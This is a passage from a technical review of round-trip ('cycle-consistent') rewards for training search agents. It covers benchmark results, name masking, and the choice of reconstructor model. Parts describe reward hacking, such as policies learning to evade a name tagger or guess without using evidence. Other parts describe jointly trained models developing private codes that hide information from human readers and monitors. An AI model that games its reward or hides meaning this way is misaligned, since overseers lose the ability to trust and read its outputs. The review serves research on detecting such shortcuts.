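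The truncated search loses reward because nothing in its record indicates that the user wanted a population. The misdirected search is harder to catch because its facts are consistent and its final answer follows from them. Checking the answer against the search results would reveal no error, but comparing the rebuilt question with the original shows that the agent answered a different question. The difference in reward may be small, however, because the two questions share most of their words.

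In another of the paper's examples, the user asks which pianist born in 1954 composed *Wenji*. The agent searches for the question as written and gets a page about Liu Wenjin, a composer born in 1937. The filter has masked the title in the query, and nothing on the page would restore it, so the search earns a low reward.

### Results on short answers

An and colleagues trained three models from the Qwen family for 300 steps on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested them on those two datasets and five others. Three of the seven datasets contain mostly simple factual questions, and four require combining several facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also served as the reconstructor, judged each answer against a reference. This overlap is probably harmless, because the reward was never based on the final answer, so the policy had no direct way to learn which answers Gemini tends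 to accept.

The table gives the average share of correct answers over the seven sets. Search-o1 prompts a model to search without training it. The rubric judge is a language model that rewards the policy for the quality of its response, the coherence of its searches and its use of the evidence. RLIF rewards the policy for confidence in its own answer.

| Method | Reference answers in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
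|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-o1 | No training | 0.486 | 0.364 | 0.607 |
| RLIF | No | 0.526 | 0.574 | 0.582 |
| Rubric judge | No | 0.580 | 0.579 | 0.624 |
| Search-R1 | Yes | 0.601 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
| Cycle-Consistent Search | No | 0.606 | 0.636 | 0.662 |

Roughly matching Search-R1 without reference answers is a real achievement, but the evidence that the method surpasses it is much weaker. The method's average lead of 0.005 on Qwen2.5-7B comes entirely from Bamboogle, where it scores 0.608 and Search-R1 scores 0.568. Bamboogle has only 125 questions (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Outcome Rewards*), so the difference is five questions, yet the set counts for a seventh of the average. Without Bamboogle, Search-R1 is ahead by 0.001.

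The lead is larger on Qwen3-32B, but Search-R1 seems to have trained poorly. It averaged 0.649 on both Qwen3 models, although one has eight times as many parameters as the other. On Natural Questions, which was part of its training data, the larger model scored 0.681 after Search-R1 training, lower than the 0.722 it scored with Search-o1's prompting alone.

The published averages also have no error bars. In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained each search agent four times. With their smaller model, their method led the best competitor on Natural Questions by 0.016, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.012 to +0.044. Their setup differs, and an average over seven sets should be steadier than a score on one. Still, gaps of 0.005 and 0.013 are too small to show which method is better.

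The comparison with the rubric judge matters more for the choice of reward, since neither method needs reference answers. On the two smaller models, Cycle-Consistent Search wins on all seven sets. The advantage is largest on questions that combine several facts, such as 0.606 against 0.495 on 2WikiMultiHopQA with Qwen3-4B. That is good evidence for the round trip. The results for the largest model look different:

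| Dataset | Cycle-Consistent Search | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| TriviaQA | 0.896 | 0.556 |
| PopQA | 0.624 | 0.645 |
| HotpotQA | 0.666 | 0.665 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| MuSiQue | 0.284 | 0.301 |
| Bamboogle | 0.712 | 0.731 |
| Average | 0.662 | 0.624 |

The rubric judge ties or wins on five of the seven sets and trails by 0.001 on HotpotQA. Its average is lower only because of TriviaQA. Without that set, its average is higher, at 0.636 to 0.623.

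The TriviaQA score is oddly low. The smaller models trained with the same rubric judge scored 0.865 and 0.893 on that dataset, and the large model scored 0.881 using Search-o1 without training. The policy may have learned a behavior that hurts its score only on TriviaQA, or something may have gone wrong in the evaluation. An and colleagues don't discuss the low score. If the large model trained with the rubric judge had matched Search-o1 on TriviaQA, its average would have been 0.671, the highest in the comparison.

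The round trip is clearly the better of the two rewards for the 4- and 7-billion-parameter models, but there is little reason to prefer it for the 32-billion-parameter model. A stronger policy may learn more from a judge's feedback, but one run at one size isn't enough to show that.

### Results on research reports

An and colleagues also tested the two smaller models on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of open-ended requests in ten domains. The models write long answers from evidence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades them against detailed criteria for qualities like factual grounding and clarity. The table shows the relative improvement of Cycle-Consistent Search over each alternative.

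| Compared with | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Search-o1 | 7.9% | 20.1% |
| Search-R1 | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| RLIF | 17.6% | 26.8% |
| Rubric judge | 10.0% | 7.9% |

Cycle-Consistent Search beat every alternative with both models. Its lead over Search-R1 was much larger here than on short answers, where the two were about level. Part of this lead is probably because training Search-R1 to give brief, exactly matching answers made it worse at this task. On Qwen2.5-7B, the percentages imply that Search-R1 scored about 6% below Search-o1, which was untrained. This harm can't explain why Cycle-Consistent Search also beat Search-o1. The reward for Cycle-Consistent Search never included the report, so its policy most likely did better by finding better material.

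A method without reference answers is most useful for open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer to match. But the models were trained only on factual questions with short answers, so it is not yet known whether a reconstructor could rebuild a long, many-sided research request from dozens of searches.

### Good searches with bad answers

An and colleagues hypothesize that a good search losslessly encodes the question. This would mean that the reconstructor can recover the question from any good search, but the reward depends on the converse, that any search from which it can recover the question is good. The converse is harder to defend and does not concern the answer.

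In another of the paper's examples, the question is whether George Adomian or Edward Keonjian lived longer. The agent finds that Keonjian lived from 1909 to 1999 and Adomian from 1922 to 1996, and the search earns a high reward. As in the lighthouse example, the reward would be the same if the agent then gave the wrong answer, or gave the right answer with invented details about Keonjian's childhood.

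GRPO adjusts the probability of everything the policy wrote, including the final answer, so a good search makes the answer that follows it more likely, whether that answer is right or wrong. The reward doesn't depend on which answer followed the search, so over many attempts these adjustments cancel and favor neither supported nor unsupported answers. The policy's answers can still improve because it has better evidence, which is presumably how accuracy rose in the experiments.

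Reconstruction can also succeed when the evidence is false. If a page gave Chicago's population as 27 million, the reconstructor could still recover the Burj Khalifa question perfectly, because the question doesn't contain the number. Questions generally omit the facts that answer them, so the reward is least sensitive to errors in the facts the user wants.

Search agents are easy to mislead in this way. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) wrote short passages that stated a false answer to a question and added paraphrased copies to a collection of Wikipedia text, where the original source remained available. They also wrote true versions that differed only in the answer. With eight false copies present, agents changed 58% to 73% of their previously correct answers to the false one. The copies filled the top search results, and agents often stopped before reaching the original source.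 In three agents examined closely, 53% to 72% of searches reached the source when there was one copy, compared with 20% to 31% when there were eight.

Yang and colleagues did not test question reconstruction, but the true and false versions of their passages differ only in the answer, so a reconstructor should be able to rebuild the question about equally well from either. The "N/A" instruction could even lead to a lower reward for the more careful agent. An agent that found only the false copies would have a consistent record, while one that kept searching and found the original source would have a contradictory record, which the reconstructor might reject.

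Their own remedy gives full reward only if the agent retrieves the original source and answers correctly. It gives nothing for declining to answer an answerable question and deducts points for a wrong answer. Combined with initial supervised training, this reward cut the share of overturned answers to 29–31%. But it requires a known answer and a marked source passage for every training question.

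### Correct answers without support

The short-answer tests measure accuracy. ResearchRubrics measures report quality, and its criteria include factual grounding, but An and colleagues give only combined scores. None of these tests checks individual claims against the passages cited for them, and the policy's training does not involve citations.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for that check. Cheng and colleagues had three annotators judge whether the retrieved text supported correct answers from search agents built on a 3-billion-parameter model, with 180 answers for each method. For an adapted version of Search-R1, the text fully supported 47% of the correct answers, failed to support 17%, and partially supported the rest. The agents presumably answered many of the questions from memory or by a lucky guess.

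Reasoning between searches has similar problems. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether an agent's reasoning after each search properly used the results. Search-R1's reasoning passed 68.5% of the time on Natural Questions and 56.4% on HotpotQA. Another agent, DeSA, was almost as accurate on Natural Questions, with 46.8% exact matches against Search-R1's 48.0%, but its reasoning passed only 25.5% of the time.

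All of these agents were trained on the correctness of their answers, so the figures don't carry over directly to Cycle-Consistent Search. It may do better at encouraging agents to gather evidence. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a shortcut in which a model trained only on outcomes retrieves evidence and then guesses instead of using it. Search-R1 gives full reward for a correct guess. Cycle-Consistent Search gives no extra reward for a guess, and an agent that skips the search leaves the reconstructor with no results to work from. This encourages the agent to search even when it could answer without searching, but doesn't encourage it to use the evidence it finds.

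Huang and colleagues provide the best indication of what a reward for searching does by itself. They trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on 14,000 questions with labeled supporting passages, rewarding one only for its answers and the other also for each search that found a new labeled passage. Like a round trip, the second reward scores the search separately from the answer, but it credits retrieval directly. With this reward, the average share of required evidence found rose from 27.5% to 32.0% on 1,200 further questions, and the score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 51.3 to 54.3 on the seven standard benchmarks.

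When the two versions had found the same share of the evidence, the version with search credit did not consistently answer better. This comparison is imperfect because the two versions reached a given share on different questions, but it suggests that the model had learned to find more evidence without learning to use it better.

The same is probably true of Cycle-Consistent Search. Finding more of the relevant evidence gives a model more chances to make supported claims, so faithfulness may well improve somewhat. An audit like the one by Cheng and colleagues could measure this with a few hundred answers, but An and colleagues did not include one.

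## Removing names and other identifiers before reconstruction

An and colleagues filter the search record before the reconstructor reads it, because an agent can easily write much of the user's question into the record. Their experiments suggest that much of the method's success comes from masking names in the search queries. The evidence for the rest of the filter is weaker. Even with its names masked, a question can still be easy to recognize.

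### How a record gives the question away

The table lists four kinds of leakage, using the question about the Carrow Point lighthouse.

| Leak | Example | What the reconstructor can do |
|---|---|---|
| A query repeats the question | The agent searches for the user's question, word for word | Copy the query |
| The final answer restates the question | "The Carrow Point lighthouse first operated in 1874, and Ellen Marsh designed it" | Turn the statement back into a question |
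| A name identifies the subject | The agent searches for "Carrow Point lighthouse" | Guess a common question about lighthouses |
| A title or reference label points to a known source | A result has the title "Carrow Point lighthouse: opening date and architect" but irrelevant text | Guess the question from the title |

Names and reference labels can also let a reconstructor regenerate a claim without reading the cited passage. For example, a reconstructor that receives only the label "Watson and Crick, 1953" can probably produce the claim that DNA is a double helix.

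Names are harder to handle than copied sentences because an agent can hardly search for something without naming it, so banning names from queries would ruin the search. The solution is to let the agent search with the full name and hide it only in the copy that the reconstructor receives.

### The two filters

Besides deleting the final answer, An and colleagues use a small name-tagging model, bert-base-NER, to find names in each search query, and replace each name found with a tag for a person, organization, location or miscellaneous name. They leave names in the titles and snippets of the search results because the reconstructor needs them to recover the names removed from the queries.

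Masking turns reconstruction into a fill-in-the-blank exercise. For example, when asked whether George Adomian or Edward Keonjian lived longer, the agent first searches for the question itself. Masking changes this query to "Which scientist lived longer, PERSON 1 or PERSON 2?" The search results contain both names and both men's dates, so the reconstructor can fill in the blanks. It must return "N/A" if the results don't show what a tag stands for or don't support the unmasked words in the queries.

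The masked query already gives the form of the question, so the search results only have to supply the names, which is much easier than working out the question from the evidence alone. A page about Adomian's research that didn't mention his dates would restore his name just as well as a page that did. Search engines also tend to return pages whose titles match the query, so a name can often be recovered from the title even when the text below it is useless. Only the "N/A" instruction protects against this.

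### What the ablation shows

An and colleagues tested the filters with *ablations*, experiments that remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. They trained versions of the agent that differed in what the reconstructor received. The full method's scores match those of the 7-billion-parameter model in the main results. The table shows three of the seven datasets and the average over all seven.

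| Reconstructor receives | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, results and final answer | 0.543 | 0.476 | 0.536 | 0.561 |
| Queries and results | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.488 | 0.545 |
| Results only | 0.589 | 0.588 | 0.520 | 0.584 |
| Masked queries and results | 0.598 | 0.567 | 0.608 | 0.606 |

The second and last rows differ only in the masking, which raised the average by 0.061 and improved the score on every dataset. Without masking, the method averaged less than the rubric judge, which scored 0.580 with the same model. Each version has only one score, but an improvement this large and consistent is unlikely to be noise.

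One possible explanation is the way GRPO scales differences in reward. If every attempt puts the whole question into a query, the reconstructor can copy it every time, and all the attempts earn nearly the same high reward. GRPO still scales up the small differences that remain, even though they have little to do with how well each attempt searched. The policy may also have learned to copy the question more often. An and colleagues don't report the rewards or queries from the unmasked versions, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

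The case for deleting the final answer is much weaker. An and colleagues conclude that both the answer and the unmasked queries provide shortcuts that weaken training. But when they removed the answer and left the queries unmasked, the average score fell from 0.561 to 0.545, with drops on six datasets and no change on TriviaQA. The queries already revealed the question, so the answer may have added no further leak while still giving the policy some useful feedback on whether its answers addressed the question.

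The published experiments don't include one in which the reconstructor receives masked queries, results and the final answer, so they don't establish whether deleting the answer helps once the queries are masked. It probably does, because an answer that restates the question would undo the masking.

The benefit of showing masked queries rather than no queries is also uncertain. Masked queries raise the average from 0.584 to 0.606, but about half of that gain comes from Bamboogle, where the difference is 11 of 125 questions. Without Bamboogle, the average rises from 0.595 to 0.606. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, showing the results alone did better, at 0.588 against 0.567.

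An and colleagues argue, plausibly, that masked queries help because they preserve the structure of the search. Biographies of Adomian and Keonjian could answer many questions, such as which man was older or where each was born, and only the query shows that the user wanted to compare their lifespans. But the agent may have copied the query's wording from the question, so the query can leak part of the question to the reconstructor. The filter allows some of this leakage by design because the reconstructor needs context to interpret the results.

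### Which words to hide

The ablation doesn't include a version that masks random words, so it can't show whether names specifically need hiding. *Hide to Guide* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes that kind of control in a related setting. The researchers trained models with GRPO while showing them an expert's solution to each problem. The solutions were useful guides but also contained the answers, so a model could earn the reward by copying.

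For search questions, they masked the final answer, the names of intermediate people and places, and the titles of supporting pages, wherever these appeared in the expert's record. They then tested the trained models on Bamboogle without any expert records:

| Training | Accuracy on Bamboogle |
|---|---|
| No expert records | 45.6% |
| Full expert records | 23.2% |
| Masked expert records | 48.8% |

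Training with full records reduced the number of correct answers by 28 out of 125, leaving the model barely better than the untrained model, which scored 20.8%. This is strong evidence that leakage can ruin training. For search, the evidence that masked records are better than no records is weak because the difference is four questions, but the method also beat ordinary GRPO on math and code.

In further tests, masking the same amount of text at random failed, and results improved as the masking better targeted the content that the reward checked. This supports choosing the masked words carefully. But the leak was in what the policy read rather than what a reconstructor read, so the result applies to round-trip rewards only by analogy.

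### What name masking leaves readable

A name filter may remove little of a query. For An and colleagues' question about who composed *Wenji*, the tagger replaces only the title in the agent's query and leaves the other six words unchanged: "Which pianist born in 1954 composed MISC 1?"

The search returned a page about Liu Wenjin that mentions a piece called *Sanmenxia Changxiangqu*. A reconstructor could wrongly fill the blank with that title and ask which pianist born in 1954 composed *Sanmenxia Changxiangqu*. That question would share most of its words with the original and could well get a high similarity score. The search gets a low reward only if the reconstructor detects that the page doesn't match the query and returns "N/A", so in this example the reward's accuracy depends more on that check than on the masking.

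The year remains because the tagger has no category for dates or numbers. In another example, the user asks about a village 75 miles from the Australian city with a population of about 225,000. The agent searches for an "Australian city with population of approximately 225,000". The filter masks only the word "Australian" and leaves the population figure, which is the most distinctive part of the query.

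Taggers also miss names. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes training a model on text with names removed so that it would learn fewer facts about particular people and places. The tagger missed 10–13% of the mentions, probably rare names more often than common ones. The paper argues that this does little harm, since rare names account for a small part of the knowledge in the text. Missed rare names may do more harm in a search reward, because a rare name can identify its question almost uniquely, and questions about obscure people are the ones for which an agent most needs to search.

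A description can identify something as well as a name does. A tagger would find no name in "the tallest building in the world", but the phrase identifies the Burj Khalifa. *Knowledgeless Language Models* acknowledges that such descriptions can still leak information. Privacy researchers have faced the same problem. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of tools for anonymizing text, cites Sweeney's 2000 finding that zip code, date of birth and gender together uniquely identify 87% of Americans.

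These gaps occur by accident in ordinary text, but training can teach a policy to exploit them. If unmasked queries earn more reward, GRPO will reinforce spellings, abbreviations and descriptions that the tagger misses. For example, if the tagger relies on capital letters, an agent might search for "wenji" in lowercase. An and colleagues don't report how often their tagger missed a name or whether the rate rose during training. Comparing the rate before and after training would be an easy way to check for this shortcut.

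A more thorough filter is possible. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes a procedure for hiding which company a financial text is about:

1. A language model masks the names of companies, people and places, along with industries, products, dates and all numbers.
2. A test checks whether the text still identifies the company.
3. If it does, the model paraphrases the text and the test runs again.
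4. If the text fails again, the next round uses more aggressive instructions.

The example given to the model replaces even the word "phone" in "the country's largest phone producer" with a tag. Masked this way, the pianist query might read "Which OCCUPATION born in TIME composed WORK?" That would stop the leak, but the query would give the reconstructor little information about what the agent was looking for. Stronger masking makes the method more like the results-only version, which had the lower average score.

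### When the name is the claim

Masking queries is relatively safe because the results still contain the names. In claim regeneration, however, the reconstructor reads the cited passage, so masking it can erase the fact being tested.

Suppose the agent claims that Ellen Marsh designed the lighthouse, but the cited passage names Thomas Reed. If the filter replaces both names with the same tag, the claim and the passage become identical. The reconstructor then regenerates the masked claim perfectly, and the false claim gets full reward. Masking dates would likewise allow full reward for a claim that says 1784 instead of 1874.

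One solution is to number the tags and use the same number for the same person throughout:

| | Original | Same tag for everyone | Numbered tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Ellen Marsh designed the lighthouse | PERSON designed the lighthouse | PERSON 1 designed the lighthouse |
| Cited passage | Thomas Reed designed the lighthouse | PERSON designed the lighthouse | PERSON 2 designed the lighthouse |
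| Can the passage lead to the claim? | No | Yes, wrongly | No |

Replacing names with numbered tags hides people's identities but still shows whether the claim and the passage are about the same person. The reconstructor can no longer name a famous architect from memory, but it can still be right or wrong about which tagged person is the architect.

Placeholders don't work as well for numbers. A reader can work out George Harrison's age from two dates in his biography, but not if the dates are replaced with DATE 1 and DATE 2. A filter that masks dates and quantities would therefore penalize claims that depend on arithmetic, even when the evidence supports them. Leaving numbers readable avoids this but lets the reconstructor use them to recognize the subject.

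### The CNN and Daily Mail reading test

No published round-trip study appears to have used numbered tags on cited evidence, but an influential reading test used such tags on a large scale. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a model could understand news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which published short bullet-point summaries with their articles. The researchers removed one name from each bullet point and asked the model to fill it in, which gave them about a million questions.

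A model could answer some of these questions without the article. One had a blank after the word "breast" in a sentence about what a high-tech bra could help to beat. Any model trained on the Daily Mail would predict "cancer", because the newspaper ran so many stories about beating it.

To prevent such guesses, Hermann and colleagues used software to find all mentions of each person, place or thing and replaced them with a numbered marker. In a story about the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson, every mention of him became "ent212". They also shuffled the numbers each time a model received the example, so it couldn't learn that "ent212" meant Clarkson. They concluded that performance on the test "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

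Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, found that the test required much less comprehension than this suggests. They built a simple classifier from features such as how often a marker appeared in the article and whether the words next to it matched the words next to the blank. It answered 67.9% of the CNN questions correctly, compared with 63.8% for the best of the original neural networks. Matching neighboring words was the most useful feature. Without it, accuracy on the development questions fell from 67.1% to 60.5%.

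They then sorted 100 of the CNN questions by hand:

| What the question required | Questions |
|---|---|
| Matching nearly identical wording | 13 |
| Recognizing a paraphrase in a single sentence | 41 |
| Using a partial clue | 19 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 |
| Unanswerable because of errors in linking mentions | 8 |
| Ambiguous or very hard, even for people | 17 |

The later paper *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension* (2016) cites Chen and colleagues' work as showing that masking was less effective than expected. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because Chen and colleagues didn't compare masked with unmasked articles, and they found the argument for masking convincing. Their results suggest that masking can stop a model from relying on what it knows about famous people, but that the model can then succeed by matching words instead of understanding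 the text.

A round-trip reward with masked evidence would probably have the same weakness. The reconstructor couldn't rely on famous names, but it could still easily regenerate a claim that shares its wording with the cited passage, even if the passage doesn't support the claim.

Masking can also introduce errors. In one of the unanswerable questions, the software gave the same organization two different markers, so the article no longer seemed to answer the question. Chen and colleagues note that masking sometimes made a question impossible for people to answer. In a training reward, errors like these would give low scores to well-supported claims. Current software should link names more accurately than the tools of 2015, but its error rate would need to be measured before anyone trained a model on such a reward.

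### Penalizing the leak instead of hiding it

Another defense is to let the reconstructor read everything and take reward away from a policy that leaks. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) does this in predicting what particular people will say. One model reads part of a conversation and what the person said next, then writes out reasoning that might have led to it. A second model receives the conversation and the reasoning, but not the person's words, and tries to reproduce them. The first model could make this easy by putting the person's words into the reasoning.

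The instructions forbid quoting or alluding to what the person said, and the reward backs this up:

reward = average alignment − 2 × repetition

Alignment measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the reconstruction matches the real words in style, intent and values. A judge model checks whether the reasoning contains those words, counting minor paraphrases as matches. If repetition is 1 when the judge finds a match and 0 otherwise, reasoning with a match scores at most −1, even if the reconstruction is perfect. Reasoning without a match scores 0 at worst, so copying always scores lower than not copying, as long as the judge detects it.

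The trained models had mixed results on Prime Minister's Questions, the sessions in which members of the British Parliament question the prime minister. Another judge compared predictions made using the models' reasoning with predictions made using ordinary after-the-fact explanations. Excluding ties, the judge favored predictions based on the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning in 70.0% of comparisons, but favored those based on the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning in only 50.0%.

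No experiment removes only the penalty, so its contribution is unknown. One comparison model trained without it and won only 38.4% of its comparisons across four kinds of conversation. But that model also wrote its reasoning without knowing what the person had said, and its reward depended on its own prediction, so the missing penalty may have had nothing to do with its poor results.

*Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding* (Zhang, Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines a penalty with a filter. In the video version of the method, a model receives a time interval, such as seconds 37 to 44, and describes what happens in it. The same model then reads the description and searches the whole video for the interval. The reward depends on how much the interval it finds overlaps with the original. A description that only gave the times would earn a perfect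 score.

They penalize descriptions that contain timestamps and delete the timestamps before the model searches for the interval. In one version, the instructions also rule out coordinates, seconds and frame numbers. The ablations vary which half of the round trip is rewarded and compare the full cycle with training on each task alone but, as with *Recon*, they don't test these protections separately.

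There is some indirect evidence that the descriptions became more informative. The researchers wrote questions about the order of events in an interval, how things changed and what the outcome was. A judge that could read the description but not watch the video checked whether the description supported the right answers. The average score rose from 14.8% to 33.3%. Hidden timestamps wouldn't help with such questions, so the gain must have come from more real information in the descriptions. The descriptions could still have contained shortcuts too, and the researchers acknowledge that their rules "cannot enumerate all implicit shortcuts".

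Timestamps are easy to detect and penalize because they have a recognizable format and a good description doesn't need them. The same is roughly true of quotations in reasoning. Names in search queries are different because penalizing them would discourage the agent from searching for the right thing. Masking is therefore better for queries, but only if the tagger finds most of the identifiers and the reconstructor rejects records that merely restore the names.

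## Who reconstructs, and what counts as recovered

Masking controls the reconstructor's input. The reward also depends on which model does the reconstructing, what it learned in training, and how researchers score its output. A poor choice in any of these can give a useless citation a high score.

### Frozen reconstructors

The simplest choice is to leave the reconstructor unchanged throughout training, as An and colleagues do. Kong and colleagues began their chemistry experiments with two copies of one model, a policy and a reconstructor. Updating both made the rewards and gradients unstable, so they froze the reconstructor.

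In one experiment, the model predicts the product of a chemical reaction from its starting materials, and a reverse step tries to recover the starting materials from that prediction. Training raised the share of exact recoveries from 54.7% to 82.1%. On a different set of reactions, the share of predictions that exactly matched the known product rose only from 55.9% to 60.1%. The gains aren't strictly comparable because the test sets differ, but they suggest that outputs can become much easier to reverse while becoming only a little more correct.

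A frozen reconstructor does not improve, so its mistakes keep distorting the reward. Kong and colleagues address this with an iterative variant that alternates between training the two directions. They first train the model to predict products while a frozen copy scores how well each prediction leads back to the starting materials. Then they freeze a copy of the improved model and use it to score the reverse task, proposing starting materials for a given product. The two tasks can use unrelated collections of reactions. Over four rounds the model improved in both directions, although some measures declined in later rounds. Kong and colleagues suspect that the model had learned most of what it could from the data and had begun to overfit.

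### Private codes

If the policy and the reconstructor train together, they can develop a code that nobody else can read. In the classic case, *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) trained the CycleGAN image-translation method on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned a photograph into a map, and another turned the map back into a photograph. The recovered photographs were nearly identical to the originals. One even reproduced the pattern of black dots on a white roof, though the roof looked solid gray on the map.

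The first network had hidden the dots in variations too faint for people to see. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map can't contain enough information to recover the original photograph. Yet training penalized every missing detail. Adding noise of about 1% of the brightness range to the map, or saving it as a compressed JPEG, ruined the recovery.

The second network also adapted during training, so that smaller and smaller alterations to a map were enough to make it produce a chosen photograph. Freezing the reconstructor prevents this adaptation, but its output can still be manipulated. Chu and colleagues found that, without changing a trained network, they could invisibly alter almost any map so that the network turned it into whatever photograph they wanted.

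A policy and its reconstructor can come to use words in ways that differ from their ordinary meaning. Suppose the policy writes "1784" whenever it means 1874, and vice versa, and the reconstructor learns to switch them back. Every reconstruction is the same as it would have been without the switch, so the reward is unchanged, but a person who reads the text gets the wrong year.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this in general for systems in which one model describes another model's internal activity in English and a third recovers the activity from the description. Let f be the writer, g the reader and σ any reversible recoding of texts. If the writer applies σ and the reader undoes it, then

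(g ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ f) = g ∘ f

The two sides give the same result for every input, so no reconstruction score can show whether a pair uses words in their usual sense. This argument holds only if the reader can learn to undo the recoding, which a frozen reader can't.

One way to check whether a pair trained together has developed a private code is to test it with a reader from outside the pair. Denamganaï did this by swapping the readers of two such systems. In one system, the outside reader did as well as the original. In the other, it did worse on some of the tests, which is a sign of a private code.

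Even with a frozen reconstructor, a policy could drift toward text that people can't understand. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes work in which prompts alone led a language model to compress text into a form that language models can read but people can't. The paper also presents a theorem that limiting this kind of drift lowers the expected reward.

Cited evidence leaves less room for a hidden code than free text does, because the policy selects sentences that other people wrote. But the selection itself could still carry a code. A policy that cites three sentences from a 1,000-sentence document has about 166 million possible choices, more than enough to encode any calendar date. A jointly trained reconstructor could in principle learn such a code and regenerate a date that none of the three sentences contains. This is an inference, and nobody appears to have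 observed it.

### Testing for a private code

Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, tested a jointly trained pair for a private code. Formal verification software checks whether a process can break a rule and produces a certificate as proof, such as a sequence of steps that leads to a violation. One small network explains the certificate in English, and another rebuilds the certificate from the explanation. The researchers damaged the explanations before the second network read them:

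| Change to the explanation | Successful round trips |
|---|---|
| None | 61.7% |
| Swap the names of two steps | 17.1% |
| Shuffle the words | 6.2% |
| Replace the content with random words | 0.0% |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the second network reads the explanation and not a hidden signal. However, their changes to the text destroy both its ordinary meaning and any code in it, so the round trip should fail whichever one the network reads. In the image experiments, failure under slight noise was evidence for a code because the noise left the map looking the same. The equivalent test for text would change the wording but keep the meaning.

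Another result from the same study is more convincing. When the second network read reference explanations, which came from expert-written templates instead of the first network, 96.4% of the certificates it rebuilt contained no wrong facts. It can therefore read ordinary descriptions. Training also pushed the first network to imitate those references, which leaves less room for a private vocabulary.

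The study also includes evidence that models can share habits without training together. Rodriguez and colleagues asked four general-purpose models to write explanations and rebuild certificates in all 16 combinations. Every model did best when paired with itself, both as writer and as reader. The average success rate was 73.7% for models paired with themselves and 69.7% for mixed pairs. A reconstructor from a different model family is therefore probably a stricter test of whether an explanation is clear to others.

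### One model in both directions

Using the policy as its own reconstructor saves memory, but the reconstructor then shares the policy's misunderstandings as well as its habits. Suppose a model misreads a bar in a chart as 40 instead of 30. It writes a question whose answer would be 40, then misreads the bar the same way when it answers that question from the chart. The two answers match, so the error earns full reward.

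In *R-C2*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by showing the model the same content in two formats, such as a web page as a screenshot and as code. Given a candidate answer, the model reads one format and writes a question that the answer would fit. It then answers the question from either format and earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the candidate and 0 otherwise. The researchers train with GRPO, using all four combinations of formats for writing and answering the question. If the model misreads a bar in a chart, the error is less likely to go undetected when the other format is a table of the numbers.

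Over seven benchmarks, the training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 65.5% to 70.3% when the model answered from text and from 76.7% to 79.5% when it answered from images. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 points with text and 1.1 with images. Training on majority votes among the model's own answers also helped both models, but less.

Whether the method avoids rewarding mistakes depends on where the candidate answers come from. They can be the model's own, which may be wrong, or reference answers from the dataset. Zhang, Dong and colleagues compared the two with the smaller model. These are the results on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs:

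| Candidate answers | Accuracy from images | Accuracy from text | Agreement between formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.1% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| The model's own | 87.3% | 71.6% | 77.6% |
| Reference answers | 88.8% | 75.2% | 80.3% |

When training used the model's own answers, the model agreed with itself almost ten points more often but was right only about one point more often, as one would expect from a reward for agreement. The headline results for this benchmark used reference answers, so they are little evidence of how the method handles its own errors. Accuracy improved more on a second benchmark, about shopping websites. Average accuracy over the two formats rose from 66.0% to 70.1% with the model's own answers, almost as high as the 70.8% with reference answers.

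Changing formats mattered less than the chart example suggests. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, average accuracy was 72.5% before training, 77.9% after training within a single format, and 78.0% after training only across formats. Training both ways raised it to 80.0%. So a model that checks itself can improve even without a second format, at least on average. But if these runs started from reference answers, the model had few mistakes to repeat.

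*R-C2* doesn't involve citations, but the same risk applies to SelfCite, which uses one model both to write claims and to regenerate them from the cited sentences. If the model consistently misreads a sentence, it will easily regenerate its own false claim from that sentence.

### Subtracting what the reconstructor already knew

A reconstructor can regenerate a claim from a useless citation if it already assigns the claim a high probability without one. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.90 to a claim about who built the Eiffel Tower when given the cited passage, and 0.85 without it. For the claim that keepers first lit the Carrow Point lamp in 1874, the probability is 0.90 with the right passage and 0.001 without it. Both claims get the same plain round-trip reward, log 0.90, or about −0.11.

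To separate the evidence from the prior knowledge, split the reward into two parts:

log p(claim | evidence) = log p(claim | no evidence) + [log p(claim | evidence) − log p(claim | no evidence)]

The first part is what the reconstructor knew already. The part in brackets is what the evidence added, and keeping only that part gives the corrected reward:

| Claim | Probability with evidence | Probability without evidence | Corrected reward |
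|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 0.90 | 0.85 | log(0.90 / 0.85) ≈ 0.06 |
| Carrow Point | 0.90 | 0.001 | log(0.90 / 0.001) ≈ 6.8 |

If the citation for the Eiffel Tower were a passage about visitor numbers, the probability would presumably stay near 0.85. The plain reward would be about −0.16, almost as high as for the right passage, and the corrected reward would be about zero.

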